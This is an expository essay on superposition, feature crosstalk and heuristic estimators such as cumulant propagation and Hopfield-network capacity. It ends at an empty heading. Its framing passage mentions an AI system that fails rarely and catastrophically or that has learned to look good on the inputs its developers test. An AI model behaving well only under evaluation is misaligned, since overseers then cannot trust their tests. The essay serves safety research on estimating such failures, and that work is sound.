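# Treating superposition crosstalk as independent noise in heuristic estimates of neural networks

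## Superposition, crosstalk and the presumption of independence

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the previous layer's list. A list of n activations is a point in n-dimensional space. Features are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog, and they often correspond to directions in that space. Superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so in superposition some feature directions are not perpendicular, and a measurement of one feature also contains small contributions from others. These unwanted contributions are crosstalk, which many papers call interference.

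Crosstalk makes it harder to predict a network's average behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A layer with 100,000 features has about five billion pairs of features, and every overlapping pair adds a term to the calculation. The approach that needs the least computation is to assume that these terms behave like independent random noise with mean zero. This assumption, the noise model, can be accurate or badly wrong, depending largely on how the overlaps line up with the features that tend to occur together.

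The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, and then train the system until the estimate is acceptably small. Counting failures on sampled inputs is little use if the system fails once in a trillion inputs, or if it has learned to look good on the inputs its developers try. ARC therefore looks for estimates deduced from the weights, which it calls mechanistic. It hopes to improve them with "advice", which is extra information about structure that training has put into the weights, but a member of the group admits that they do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. Crosstalk that training has arranged would be structure of this kind, and an estimate that treats it as noise could be far off for a rare event.

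### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture that most later work starts from. Let a layer have m dimensions and represent d features. Write x_j for the value of feature j on a given input (zero if the feature is absent) and w_j for its direction, a vector of length one. The activation vector is then the sum

h = Σ_j x_j w_j.

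The feature values themselves may be complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from feature values to activations, is linear.

To read off feature i, take the inner product of h with w_i. Because w_i has length one, the result splits in two:

w_i · h = x_i + c_i, where c_i = Σ G_ij x_j, summed over all j other than i.

Here G_ij = w_i · w_j is the overlap of features i and j, x_i is the signal and c_i is the crosstalk. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the same split in a more general form, where the reading direction need not equal w_i and a residual term collects whatever the list of features leaves out. Both additions matter in practice, because a later layer can read along a direction that avoids some of the overlaps, and because researchers don't know the true list of features in a trained network and have to estimate it.

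A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is weak evidence of superposition. If two features lie along perpendicular directions rotated 45° from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though there is no crosstalk. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition through the inner products of the feature directions, which a rotation leaves unchanged. They also require that one decoder can recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

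Features that outnumber the dimensions must overlap. For d unit vectors in m dimensions, with d greater than m, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs add up to at least d(d − m)/m. To see this, consider the matrix of all inner products, which has ones on its diagonal and therefore trace d. Since it has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the squares of its entries sum to at least d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal gives the bound, which averages to d/m − 1 per feature. If there are ten features per dimension, and the features are independent with equal variance, crosstalk has on average at least nine times the variance of the signal.

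Sparsity keeps the crosstalk small. If each feature equals 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise, then at the minimum overlap for ten features per dimension, the crosstalk on a typical feature has a standard deviation of about 0.09. That is small compared with the signal of 1 when the feature is present. Elhage and colleagues give this as one reason why superposition can be useful. The other is that a nonlinear function applied after the readout can filter out small amounts of crosstalk.

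### Three features in two dimensions

Three unit vectors in a plane can lie at 120° to one another, an arrangement that also appears in trained toy models. Every pair has overlap −1/2, so the readout of feature 1 is x_1 − x_2/2 − x_3/2. The squared overlaps over the six ordered pairs sum to 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, the minimum for d = 3 and m = 2.

Shi and colleagues work through two inputs. In the first, only feature 1 is active, with value t, and the three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Toy models commonly pass the readouts through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and this makes all three values exactly right. In the second, all three features are active with value t. The three vectors sum to zero, so h is zero and the crosstalk on each feature is −t, which cancels the signal. No decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

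The overlaps are the same in both cases, but the crosstalk is harmless in one and causes failure in the other. Estimating average behaviour therefore requires knowing how often features occur together, and the noise model includes a default assumption about this.

### Heuristic estimators

The default has a long history in mathematics. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the observation that mathematicians often reach a reasonable best guess for a quantity they cannot calculate or prove anything about. It defines a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formally specified quantity X and a set of arguments about X, and returns a best guess for X based on them. The estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments, and a new argument may change that number, whereas a proof checker gives no answer until it receives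 a valid proof.

Such guesses rely by default on the presumption of independence, which is the rule of estimating E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] when no argument so far gives a reason to think X and Y are related.

Their main example, taken from the mathematician Terence Tao, is the number of twin primes up to N, meaning pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives a probability of 1/ln² N and so about N/ln² N pairs. But the two events are related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 multiplies the estimate by 3/4, because the chance that 3 divides neither x nor x + 2 is 1/3, while independence would give 4/9. The corrections for 5 and 7 are factors of 15/16 and 35/36, and larger primes contribute similarly. Together,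 all known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

The only primes of the form x and x + 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Yet the default estimate for such pairs is again N/ln² N, and a further use of the presumption gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many. Parity, which requires only a modest correction to the twin prime estimate, invalidates this one. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the probability of 1 covered only the uncertainty from chance and left out the possibility that someone would notice a relation between the two events. Any error bar from the noise model has the same limitation, because it is calculated on the assumption that the model is right.

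Another of their examples is closer to a neural network. A small logic circuit has three random input bits, and its last gate outputs 1 when the outputs of two earlier gates differ. Each of those gates outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so treating them as independent gives the circuit a 47% chance of outputting 1. The true probability is 25%, because the two gates share an input bit and are highly correlated. Readouts in superposition similarly share inputs, because one active feature adds crosstalk to the readout of every direction it overlaps.

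Heuristic estimates are still useful because running the circuit on random inputs, which avoids this kind of error, is infeasible for very rare events. Christiano and colleagues note that distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 takes about 2^256 samples, while an argument from the circuit's structure can sometimes do it with exponentially less work. They also value such an argument because it explains the answer, which a count of outcomes does not.

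### Cumulants

Cumulants are a convenient way to record how far a set of quantities departs from independence. The first cumulant of X is its mean, κ(X) = E[X]. The second cumulant of X and Y is their covariance,

κ(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y],

which becomes the variance when Y is X itself. The presumption of independence for a product of two quantities amounts to setting this number to zero. The third cumulant is what remains of E[XYZ] once the means and covariances have accounted for all they can:

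κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − κ(X, Y)E[Z] − κ(X, Z)E[Y] − κ(Y, Z)E[X].

The third cumulant of a single quantity measures skew, the tendency of a distribution to stretch further on one side. A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has zero third and higher cumulants, so these cumulants also measure departure from a Gaussian.

The third cumulant can detect dependence that the second, the covariance, does not. Let X and Y be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let Z be their product. Every pair is independent and has covariance zero, but the three variables are not jointly independent, because XYZ is always 1. Their third cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is therefore also 1.

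The first two cumulants of the crosstalk c_i follow from its definition. The mean is Σ G_ij E[x_j], a sum over features, and the variance is Σ G_ij G_ik κ(x_j, x_k), a sum over pairs of features. The third cumulant is a sum over triples. Cumulant propagation, the technique behind several of the estimators that ARC studies, computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. The number of terms grows so fast with each order that it usually has to treat some of them as zero.

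Leaving terms out can also cause errors. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z. Nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z. Assuming it is zero makes the variance of X − 2Y + Z equal to −1.2, but a variance can't be negative. A better guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y. This makes the variance 0.42. Zero is a sensible default when nothing is known about two quantities, but here the covariances with Y were indirect evidence that X and Z are related.

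### Randomness over inputs and randomness over weights

"Crosstalk is random" can mean that the inputs are random or that the weights are. Drawing inputs at random with the weights fixed makes the feature values x_j vary while the overlaps G_ij stay constant. Drawing weights at random with the input fixed makes the overlaps vary while the feature values stay constant.

Much of the noise model follows automatically when the weights are random. Suppose we draw each feature direction w_j independently from a distribution that favors no orientation. Then w_j and −w_j are equally likely, so each term G_ij x_j has mean zero. For two different features j and k, the product of their terms also has mean zero, because flipping w_j flips the sign of the product. The terms are therefore uncorrelated over draws of the weights, even if features j and k occur together on every input.

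When the network is fixed and only the inputs vary, the crosstalk has mean Σ G_ij E[x_j], which will rarely be exactly zero. The covariance of the terms from features j and k is G_ij G_ik κ(x_j, x_k), so features that occur together give correlated terms wherever both overlap feature i.

An estimator for one particular network needs the average over inputs, but published guarantees often mix averages over inputs with averages over weights. For example, ARC describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, the plainest type of neural network, over Gaussian inputs. Its accuracy is guaranteed on average over random weights. This is reasonable for a network with random weights, but a trained network has one set of weights, which optimisation selected for performing well, and the algorithm's error on that set could still be large.

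### Four claims inside the noise model

With the weights fixed and the inputs random, the noise model amounts to four claims about the crosstalk c_i:

1. It has mean zero: E[c_i] = 0.
2. Its terms are uncorrelated with each other: κ(G_ij x_j, G_ik x_k) = 0 for any two different features j and k.
3. It is uncorrelated with the signal it lands on: κ(x_i, c_i) = 0.
4. Its distribution is close to Gaussian, so that its third and higher cumulants are small for its variance.

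The example of three directions in the plane shows how these can differ. Each feature equals 1 on a third of all inputs and 0 otherwise, and we change only which features occur together.

| Which features occur together | Variance of c_1 | Covariance of c_1 with x_1 | Average squared readout of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 1/9 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 and 3 always coincide, independently of 1 | 2/9 | 0 | 4/9 |
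| Exactly one of the three is active on each input | 1/18 | 1/9 | 1/2 |

Claim 1 fails in every row because the crosstalk has mean −1/3 throughout. This is the easiest failure to repair, since a network can correct the mean by adding a constant, called a bias, to each feature's readout. But we can't infer the correlations from the mean. ARC gives an example from number theory, the function that equals +1 for integers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Mathematicians have proved that its average tends to zero, but they have not yet proved that its values at different integers behave as if uncorrelated.

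The average readout is zero in all three rows because the average of a sum does not depend on correlations between its terms. Correlations matter once the network applies a nonlinear function, such as squaring, and the averages then differ between rows.

Claim 2 fails in the second row, where two terms that always coincide double the variance of the crosstalk. With many terms, even tiny correlations between pairs can have a large effect. For N terms of equal variance s², with correlation r between every pair, the variance of the sum is N s² (1 + (N − 1) r). With a thousand terms and r = 0.01, the variance is about eleven times what the noise model gives. With r = −1/999, the variance is zero, so the crosstalk is constant. Someone inspecting the pairs one at a time could easily dismiss correlations of either size.

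In the third row, the signal determines the crosstalk c_1, which is 0 when feature 1 is present and −1/2 when it is absent, so claim 3 fails. Claim 2 also fails, because features 2 and 3 are never active together. This crosstalk helps the network by widening the gap between the readouts for "present" and "absent". Correlated crosstalk can therefore make the noise model too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

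Claim 4 can fail even if the other three hold. A sum of many small independent terms tends towards a Gaussian, but sparse features leave only a few terms active at a time, so the crosstalk may be near zero on most inputs and large on a few. This may make little difference to an average over ordinary inputs, but it matters more for rare events, whose probabilities depend on the far tail of the distribution. Even a modest error in the variance makes a large difference there. If the crosstalk is Gaussian but its true standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate, the probability of exceeding five estimated standard deviations is nearly ten times the estimated probability.

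## Mathematical results for random weights

Suppose each of the d features gets a direction drawn independently and uniformly at random from the unit sphere in m dimensions. We can rotate the axes so that w_i points along the first one, which makes the overlap G_ij the first coordinate of the random unit vector w_j. The squares of w_j's m coordinates sum to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/m. Each coordinate is also distributed symmetrically about zero, so G_ij has mean zero and variance 1/m. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap has magnitude about 0.03.

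If k other features are active with value 1, the crosstalk c_i is a sum of k such overlaps. These overlaps are uncorrelated over draws of the directions, so the sum has variance k/m and standard deviation √(k/m). With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, each active on one input in a thousand, about ten features are active at a time and the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about 0.1. This is only slightly larger than the 0.09 or so given by the best possible arrangement of the directions.

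The worst-case bound is much less reassuring. Shi and colleagues show that if at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, the crosstalk cannot exceed k times the largest overlap in the layer. Among the 50 million pairs in the example, the largest overlap is about 0.18, so with ten active features the bound is about 1.8, well above the signal of 1. The crosstalk comes near that bound only if all ten active features overlap one direction strongly and with the same sign, which almost never happens when features are independent.

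### One draw of the weights

With the directions fixed, the crosstalk has a nonzero mean over inputs, whose typical size we can now calculate. Let the features be independent, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The mean of c_i is then p Σ G_ij. The sum contains d − 1 random overlaps and has a typical size of √(d/m), so the mean has a typical size of p√(d/m). The standard deviation over inputs is about √(p(1 − p)) √(d/m). Dividing one by the other gives

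typical mean / standard deviation = √(p/(1 − p)).

This is about 3% when p = 0.001 and 100% when p = 0.5. The numbers of features and dimensions cancel, so widening the layer does not reduce it. The means take little compute, because the average activation vector is p Σ w_j, and its dot product with each feature direction gives the mean for that feature.

Random directions also make crosstalk much less sensitive to features that occur together. If every pair of features has correlation r, the variance of the crosstalk on feature i changes by a factor of about 1 + r(Z² − 1), where Z is the sum of the overlaps divided by its typical size √(d/m). Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so r = 0.01 typically changes the variance by about 1%. The same correlation multiplied the variance by eleven in the earlier example of a thousand terms, where all the terms were positively correlated.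 With random overlaps, about half the pairs of terms have correlation +0.01 and half have −0.01, so their contributions nearly cancel.

The noise model can get the variance right and still badly underestimate the probability of large crosstalk, even with random weights and independent features. Crosstalk is close to Gaussian only for a fixed number of active features, and that number varies from input to input. In the example, a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million that crosstalk exceeds 0.5. Allowing for the varying number of active features raises the probability to about 6 in a million, some twenty times higher. Most of that comes from inputs with 14 to 19 active features, compared with an average of ten.

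### Networks designed to compute in superposition

So far the layer has only stored features. Several groups have designed networks that also compute new features in superposition, and their proofs depend on crosstalk staying small on almost every allowed input.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) counts a yes/no feature as represented with interference ε if some fixed linear readout is within ε of the feature's value on every input. The task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of d features in one layer of m neurons, when only a small, fixed number of features can be active at once. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair.

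Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with probability log² d/√m per connection, and sets its threshold so that it fires when at least two of its features are active. Any given pair of features shares about log⁴ d neurons, and the readout for the pair averages their outputs. If only one feature of the pair is active, a shared neuron fires wrongly when some other active feature also connects to it, which happens for only a small fraction of the shared neurons. The resulting error in the average is of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

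These factors are large. Shi and colleagues point out that the required width contains log₂⁸ d, which is about 2.5 × 10^10 for a million features. The result describes how crosstalk scales but gives no useful width for a real network.

Hänni and colleagues also prove a version in which the first layer's weights are independent Gaussian draws and its biases are zero. The readout for the AND of two features adds the activations of the neurons to which both features connect with weights of the same sign, subtracts the activations of the others, and rescales the result. Signals from the pair add up when both features are active, and everything else enters with effectively random signs. The error is again about 1/√m. *Compressed Computation* (2025) provides a small empirical parallel in a toy model of the same task. When the first layer was frozen at random values, training still led to a similar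 pattern of readouts. The binary weights that the model's circuit normally uses improved the loss only by a constant factor.

Errors could grow exponentially with depth, because each layer after the first receives the previous layer's crosstalk as part of its input. To counter this, Hänni and colleagues insert error-correction layers, which take a slightly noisy encoding of yes/no values and return a cleaner one. Their guarantee for deep networks holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

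Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, remove the error completely at each step. Their network computes a chosen list of F pairwise ANDs exactly, using on the order of √F log F neurons, provided that the number of active features stays below a constant. Much of the design routes inputs to dedicated but overlapping groups of neurons. They also prove that the number of neurons cannot be reduced much further, because different lists of ANDs need different weights, and there are so many possible lists that the weights must hold at least on the order of F log F bits. A layer of m neurons can therefore compute at most about m²/log m such features, although it can store exponentially many.

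Keeping errors independent across layers takes some effort, as *Circuits in Superposition 2* illustrates. It embeds T small networks, or circuits, each b neurons wide, in one network of width n, with at most z circuits in use on any input. An earlier post in the series had miscalculated how errors spread through several layers. In the corrected version, active circuits leak into inactive ones, causing errors of about √(zb/n) there. In the second layer, these errors return to the active circuits and add up to about √(zT) b/n, which grows with the total number of circuits, including those not in use. With 2,000 circuits of four neurons, a network of width 1,000 and three circuits in use, the errors are about 0.11 in the inactive circuits and 0.31 in the active ones, leaving out constant factors.

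The calculation assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, and the design lets two neurons from different circuits share at most one neuron of the large network. (*Rotations in Superposition*, a later post, also relies on this limit.) This limit is not enough if circuits share neurons with the same other circuits at every layer. An inactive circuit that had just picked up noise from an active one would then be especially likely to pass it back. The noise would be correlated with the path by which it returns, and the errors would be much larger. The construction avoids this by randomly reassigning neurons at every layer. Its designers realised how important this step was only when they wrote the code.

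The most instructive detail in these papers for the noise model seems to me to be the source of the independence. Hänni and colleagues get it from random connections, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* gets it from careful allocation plus a shuffle. None of these designs learns its directions, and there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would produce a similar shuffle.

### Cumulant propagation, step by step

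An estimator has to accept whatever weights it gets and can't choose them to make the errors manageable, as a designer can. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study this problem for multilayer perceptrons with n neurons in every layer, Gaussian inputs, and weights drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights, without running it on any inputs.

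In the first layer, the covariance of two neurons' inputs is the inner product of their rows of weights. Apart from scale, this is the overlap of two random directions, so the correlation between two neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256. Cumulant propagation starts from the network's known input distribution and alternates between two steps.

1. **The matrix step.** Multiplying by a weight matrix W turns a mean vector μ into Wμ and a covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. Third cumulants transform with three copies of W, fourth cumulants with four, and so on. This step is exact for whatever cumulants the algorithm has kept.
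2. **The activation step.** The network now applies a nonlinear function φ, such as a ReLU, to each neuron. The algorithm writes φ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials of increasing degree that are uncorrelated with one another under a bell curve. It then computes the new cumulants from the coefficients of this sum and the old cumulants, keeping only the leading terms.

For two neurons with jointly Gaussian inputs Z_i and Z_j, the activation step uses the formula

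Cov[φ(Z_i), φ(Z_j)] = Σ_k a_k(i) a_k(j) Cov[Z_i, Z_j]^k / k!, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, ...

where a_k(i) is the k-th Hermite coefficient of φ for neuron i, and a_1 is simply the average slope of φ. Take a ReLU and inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The average slope is 1/2, so the leading term is a quarter of the old covariance. At a covariance of 0.06 the next term is only about 2% as large, and the algorithm can drop it safely.

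K is the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm keeps. With K = 1, it keeps the mean of every neuron and the average variance across the layer. It then treats the activations entering a neuron as uncorrelated, each with this variance, and their weighted sum as Gaussian. This is almost the noise model, but the algorithm calculates the mean, which the noise model would set to zero. K = 2 adds the covariance of every pair of neurons, and K = 3 adds the third cumulants.

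### Accuracy and cost

For networks of fixed depth, the mean squared error of the algorithm is of order 1/n^K. Sampling N inputs gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/N, so even the K = 1 estimate, which takes little more compute than running the network once or twice, is about as accurate as sampling a number of inputs proportional to n. For random weights, the noise model with a corrected mean is therefore a good approximation that improves with width, and higher cumulants improve it further.

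Each additional order multiplies the running time of the basic algorithm by about n. For K ≥ 3, storing the highest-order cumulants more compactly saves a factor of n without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues prove that this version reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time of order n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n². It also covers only polynomial activation functions, though Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to others and use ReLUs in their main experiments.

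The experiments covered networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and used the average over about 17 billion sampled inputs as the true answer. At width 256, the best versions did better than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

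Depth is a weakness of the method. The authors conjecture that its error grows like (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, raising K can make the estimate worse. The comparison with sampling also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

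The rare-event test is closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and width 256 and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the K = 3 algorithm about as many operations as it takes to run 5,695 samples. Sampling with that many operations is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 2 in a million, and outperformed all the alternatives they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

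Even with a relative error of 30%, the calculation follows the tail closely in these networks. To be as accurate, a Gaussian estimate of a probability this small would need the standard deviation correct to within about 1.5%.

### Repeated indices

Some terms are not small even with random weights. When the covariance formula is applied to a single neuron (i = j), the covariance is the neuron's own variance, which is 1 before the ReLU in the example. The leading term gives a variance of 0.25 after the ReLU, but the true value is about 0.34. Dropping the remaining terms therefore loses 27% of the variance, and making the network wider does not reduce that loss.

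Only n of the n² entries of a covariance matrix are variances, but errors in them accumulate because of how the next layer combines the entries. The variance of neuron j enters the variance of neuron i in the next layer with weight W_ij², which is never negative. The covariance of two different neurons j and k enters with weight W_ij W_ik, which is as often negative as positive, so errors in the covariances largely cancel.

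Wu and colleagues handle these terms separately. For K = 2, they calculate each neuron's variance directly from a one-dimensional integral. At higher orders, they similarly calculate other cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. When K is odd, they also keep a single sum of the next-order terms in which every neuron appears in pairs, which is why the K = 1 algorithm includes an average variance.

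When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width. The simplified algorithm no longer matched sampling in wide networks, whatever the value of K.

The variance of crosstalk contains a term G_ij² for every feature j, and these terms cannot cancel. Treating the overlaps as independent with mean zero is reasonable in this setting, but their squares have mean 1/m, and an estimator that also set the squares to zero would give an estimate of zero crosstalk.

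ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* gives an example in which random signs make estimation easier. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. If the entries are randomly +1 or −1, any two of these products are uncorrelated, and matching the accuracy of sampling is trivial. ARC's method still does not match that accuracy when the entries are randomly 0 or 1, a case where products that share entries are correlated.

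### From neurons to features

The theorem of Wu and colleagues is about neurons in networks with as many inputs as neurons in each layer, and it assumes independent Gaussian inputs. Features and superposition do not appear in the proof, so applying the theorem to crosstalk between learned features is an inference. It has some support, because crosstalk is also a weighted sum of many quantities, with inner products of directions as the weights. If the feature directions were effectively random, the same cancellations should occur. Sparse features would still need more care than Gaussian inputs, because the varying number of active features changed the tail considerably in the case above.

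Learned directions are a bigger problem because the guarantee covers random networks. It implies that at most 1% of them have a squared error above a hundred times the average, but a trained network could easily be in that 1%, or be of a kind that random draws almost never produce. ARC says its estimators need no extra explanation for a randomly initialised network because the network has no structure to point out. After training, ARC expects particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian to matter much more, and its present algorithm cannot identify which ones to keep.

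## Mathematical results for trained weights

Training adjusts a network's overlaps to suit its inputs, so the main assumption behind the results for random weights no longer holds. The overlaps then depend on which features occur together, and crosstalk terms that would be uncorrelated with random weights can cancel or reinforce one another.

The average squared crosstalk on feature i is

E[c_i²] = Σ_j Σ_k G_ij G_ik E[x_j x_k], summed over all j and k other than i.

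If a layer reads feature i linearly and without a bias, this is also its average squared error on that feature. The noise model keeps only the terms with j = k, which gives Σ G_ij² E[x_j²]. Gradient descent reduces the full error, including the terms with j ≠ k. The derivative of that error with respect to an overlap G_ij is 2E[c_i x_j], which depends on the total crosstalk c_i. A large overlap can therefore stay large if other features' crosstalk offsets its contribution whenever feature j is active.

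Suppose features 2 and 3 always occur together, with value 1 on a fraction p of inputs, and their overlaps with feature 1 are 0.5 and −0.3. The crosstalk on feature 1 is then 0.2 whenever they occur. If gradient descent could adjust the two overlaps freely, their derivatives would be equal, so both would fall by the same amount until they reached 0.4 and −0.4. The crosstalk would then be zero, although the second overlap would have grown in size. The true average squared crosstalk would fall from 0.04p to 0, but the noise model's estimate would fall only from 0.34p to 0.32p.

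A real network can't adjust its overlaps freely, because they are inner products of directions in a limited space. This makes cancellation more valuable in superposition, where the sum of the squared overlaps has a minimum. If all features have the same average square, the noise model's estimate of the total crosstalk has a minimum too, and a layer that has reached it can reduce its crosstalk further only through the terms with j ≠ k. Those terms can reduce it only slightly when features are independent, but much more when the same groups of features keep occurring together.

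The crosstalk cancels only when the features in a group occur together. In the example, an input with feature 2 but not feature 3 has crosstalk of 0.4. If such inputs are rare in training, they barely affect the error, so gradient descent doesn't remove the overlaps. An estimator that assumed complete cancellation would then be nearly right about the average squared crosstalk but badly wrong about the rare inputs, which could be the ones that cause a failure.

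Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that training can also correlate crosstalk with the signal it is added to. They found this in autoencoders whose features help to reconstruct one another.

### What a bias changes

With a bias b_i added to the readout, the average squared error becomes E[(c_i + b_i)²]. The best choice is b_i = −E[c_i], which leaves only the variance of the crosstalk. Covariances then replace the averages E[x_j x_k] in the double sum. Prieto and colleagues note that the best bias in linear autoencoders likewise effectively subtracts each feature's mean.

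A bias can cancel the mean crosstalk, so training with biases less strongly favors overlaps that average zero. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, each equal to 1 on one input in a thousand, and their overlaps with feature i all have size g. If half the overlaps are positive and half negative, the average squared crosstalk is about 10g². If they all have the same sign, it is about 110g², because the crosstalk now has a mean of 10g. Without a bias, gradient descent therefore strongly favors a balance of signs. With the best bias, the error is about 10g² in both cases, so gradient descent no longer favors balance. A trained layer with biases may thus have overlaps whose average is far from zero, and an estimator that assumes mean-zero crosstalk would need to include both the biases and the means or leave out both.

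A ReLU weakens the pressure further. If the bias is negative enough, the ReLU turns small crosstalk on an absent feature into exactly zero, so the overlaps that caused it add nothing to the error on that feature. In an extreme case, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fixes the feature directions at random and trains only a matrix between encoding and readout, plus a bias before a final ReLU. Their overlaps stay random, although the trained matrix can still change how strongly one feature affects another's readout.

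### How small correlations add up

Under the equal-correlation formula, the variance of a sum of N terms is 1 + (N − 1)r times the noise model's estimate, where r is the correlation between each pair of terms. For a thousand terms, this factor is about eleven when r = 0.01 and one thousandth when r = −0.001.

The errors are larger for rare events. Suppose the crosstalk is Gaussian and causes a failure when it exceeds five estimated standard deviations. Under the noise model, the probability of failure is about 3 in 10 million. If r = 0.01, the true standard deviation is 3.3 times the estimate, so the threshold is only 1.5 true standard deviations away. The probability of failure is then about 6.6%, more than 200,000 times higher. If r = −0.001, the threshold is 158 true standard deviations away and failure essentially never happens.

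For a thousand terms, a correlation r shared by all pairs can range from −1/999, where the variance is zero, to 1, where the variance is a thousand times the estimate. The terms can therefore cancel completely when the correlation is only about −0.001, which would take millions of samples to distinguish from zero in any one pair.

In a trained layer, the correlations differ from pair to pair, but if the terms have equal variance, the formula still holds with r as the average over pairs. Gradient descent tends to lower this average where crosstalk raises the error, so the noise model will often overestimate the variance on inputs like those in training. Positively correlated crosstalk can still remain in a layer if a later nonlinearity removes its effect or if it strengthens the right signal.

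### Two ways to store memories

Associative memories show the difference between noise-like and cancelling crosstalk especially clearly. A Hopfield network has N neurons, each with value +1 or −1, and stores P patterns, each of which is a setting of all the neurons. Each neuron repeatedly takes the sign of a weighted sum of the others. A working network that starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern settles into that pattern or a state very close to it.

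Write ξ_i^μ for the value of neuron i in pattern μ. The Hebbian rule sets the weight between neurons i and j to

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ.

When the network is in pattern ν, the weighted sum at neuron i is nearly ξ_i^ν plus crosstalk from the other patterns. *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) reviews the standard calculation, which shows that for random patterns this crosstalk is distributed like a sum of (P − 1)(N − 1) independent terms, each +1/N or −1/N here. Its variance is therefore about P/N. A neuron flips to the wrong value if the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than 1.

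Hopfield had used simulations and a Gaussian noise argument to estimate the capacity at between 0.1N and 0.2N patterns. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated a limit of about 0.138N with methods from the physics of disordered magnets. Just below this limit, the network recalls each pattern with about 1.5% of the neurons wrong. To recall patterns without errors, it must store fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore store about 138 patterns if a few errors are allowed, and about 72 if none are.

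The noise model works well here but isn't exact. At a load of 0.138N, a variance of P/N implies that about 0.4% of neurons flip when the network starts in a stored pattern. Those flips change the sums at other neurons and cause more errors. Amit and colleagues include this feedback, and their equations give a noise variance about 50% above P/N at this limit. Above this load, errors can spread and ruin the recall, which *Learning About Learning* (2026), a tutorial on the physics of neural networks, describes as an avalanche. The 0.138N figure also assumes random patterns. According to *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017), fixed estimates of capacity are often inaccurate because crosstalk depends on how biased and correlated the stored patterns are.

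The pseudo-inverse rule chooses the weights so that the crosstalk cancels. Let C be the matrix of pattern overlaps, with entries C_μν = (1/N) Σ_i ξ_i^μ ξ_i^ν. The rule is

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ Σ_ν ξ_i^μ (C⁻¹)_μν ξ_j^ν.

Replacing C⁻¹ with the identity matrix gives the Hebbian rule again. With C⁻¹, J is the projection onto the space spanned by the patterns, so it maps each stored pattern to itself and any vector perpendicular to all of them to zero.

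Personnaz, Guyon and Dreyfus (1985), in *Information storage and retrieval in spin-glass like neural networks*, showed that one can calculate weights that make almost any chosen set of states stable. Kanter and Sompolinsky (1987), in *Associative recall of memory without errors*, analysed a version of their network and found that it recalls any set of up to N linearly independent patterns without error. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) notes that the patterns can be correlated.

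### What the noise model predicts for the second network

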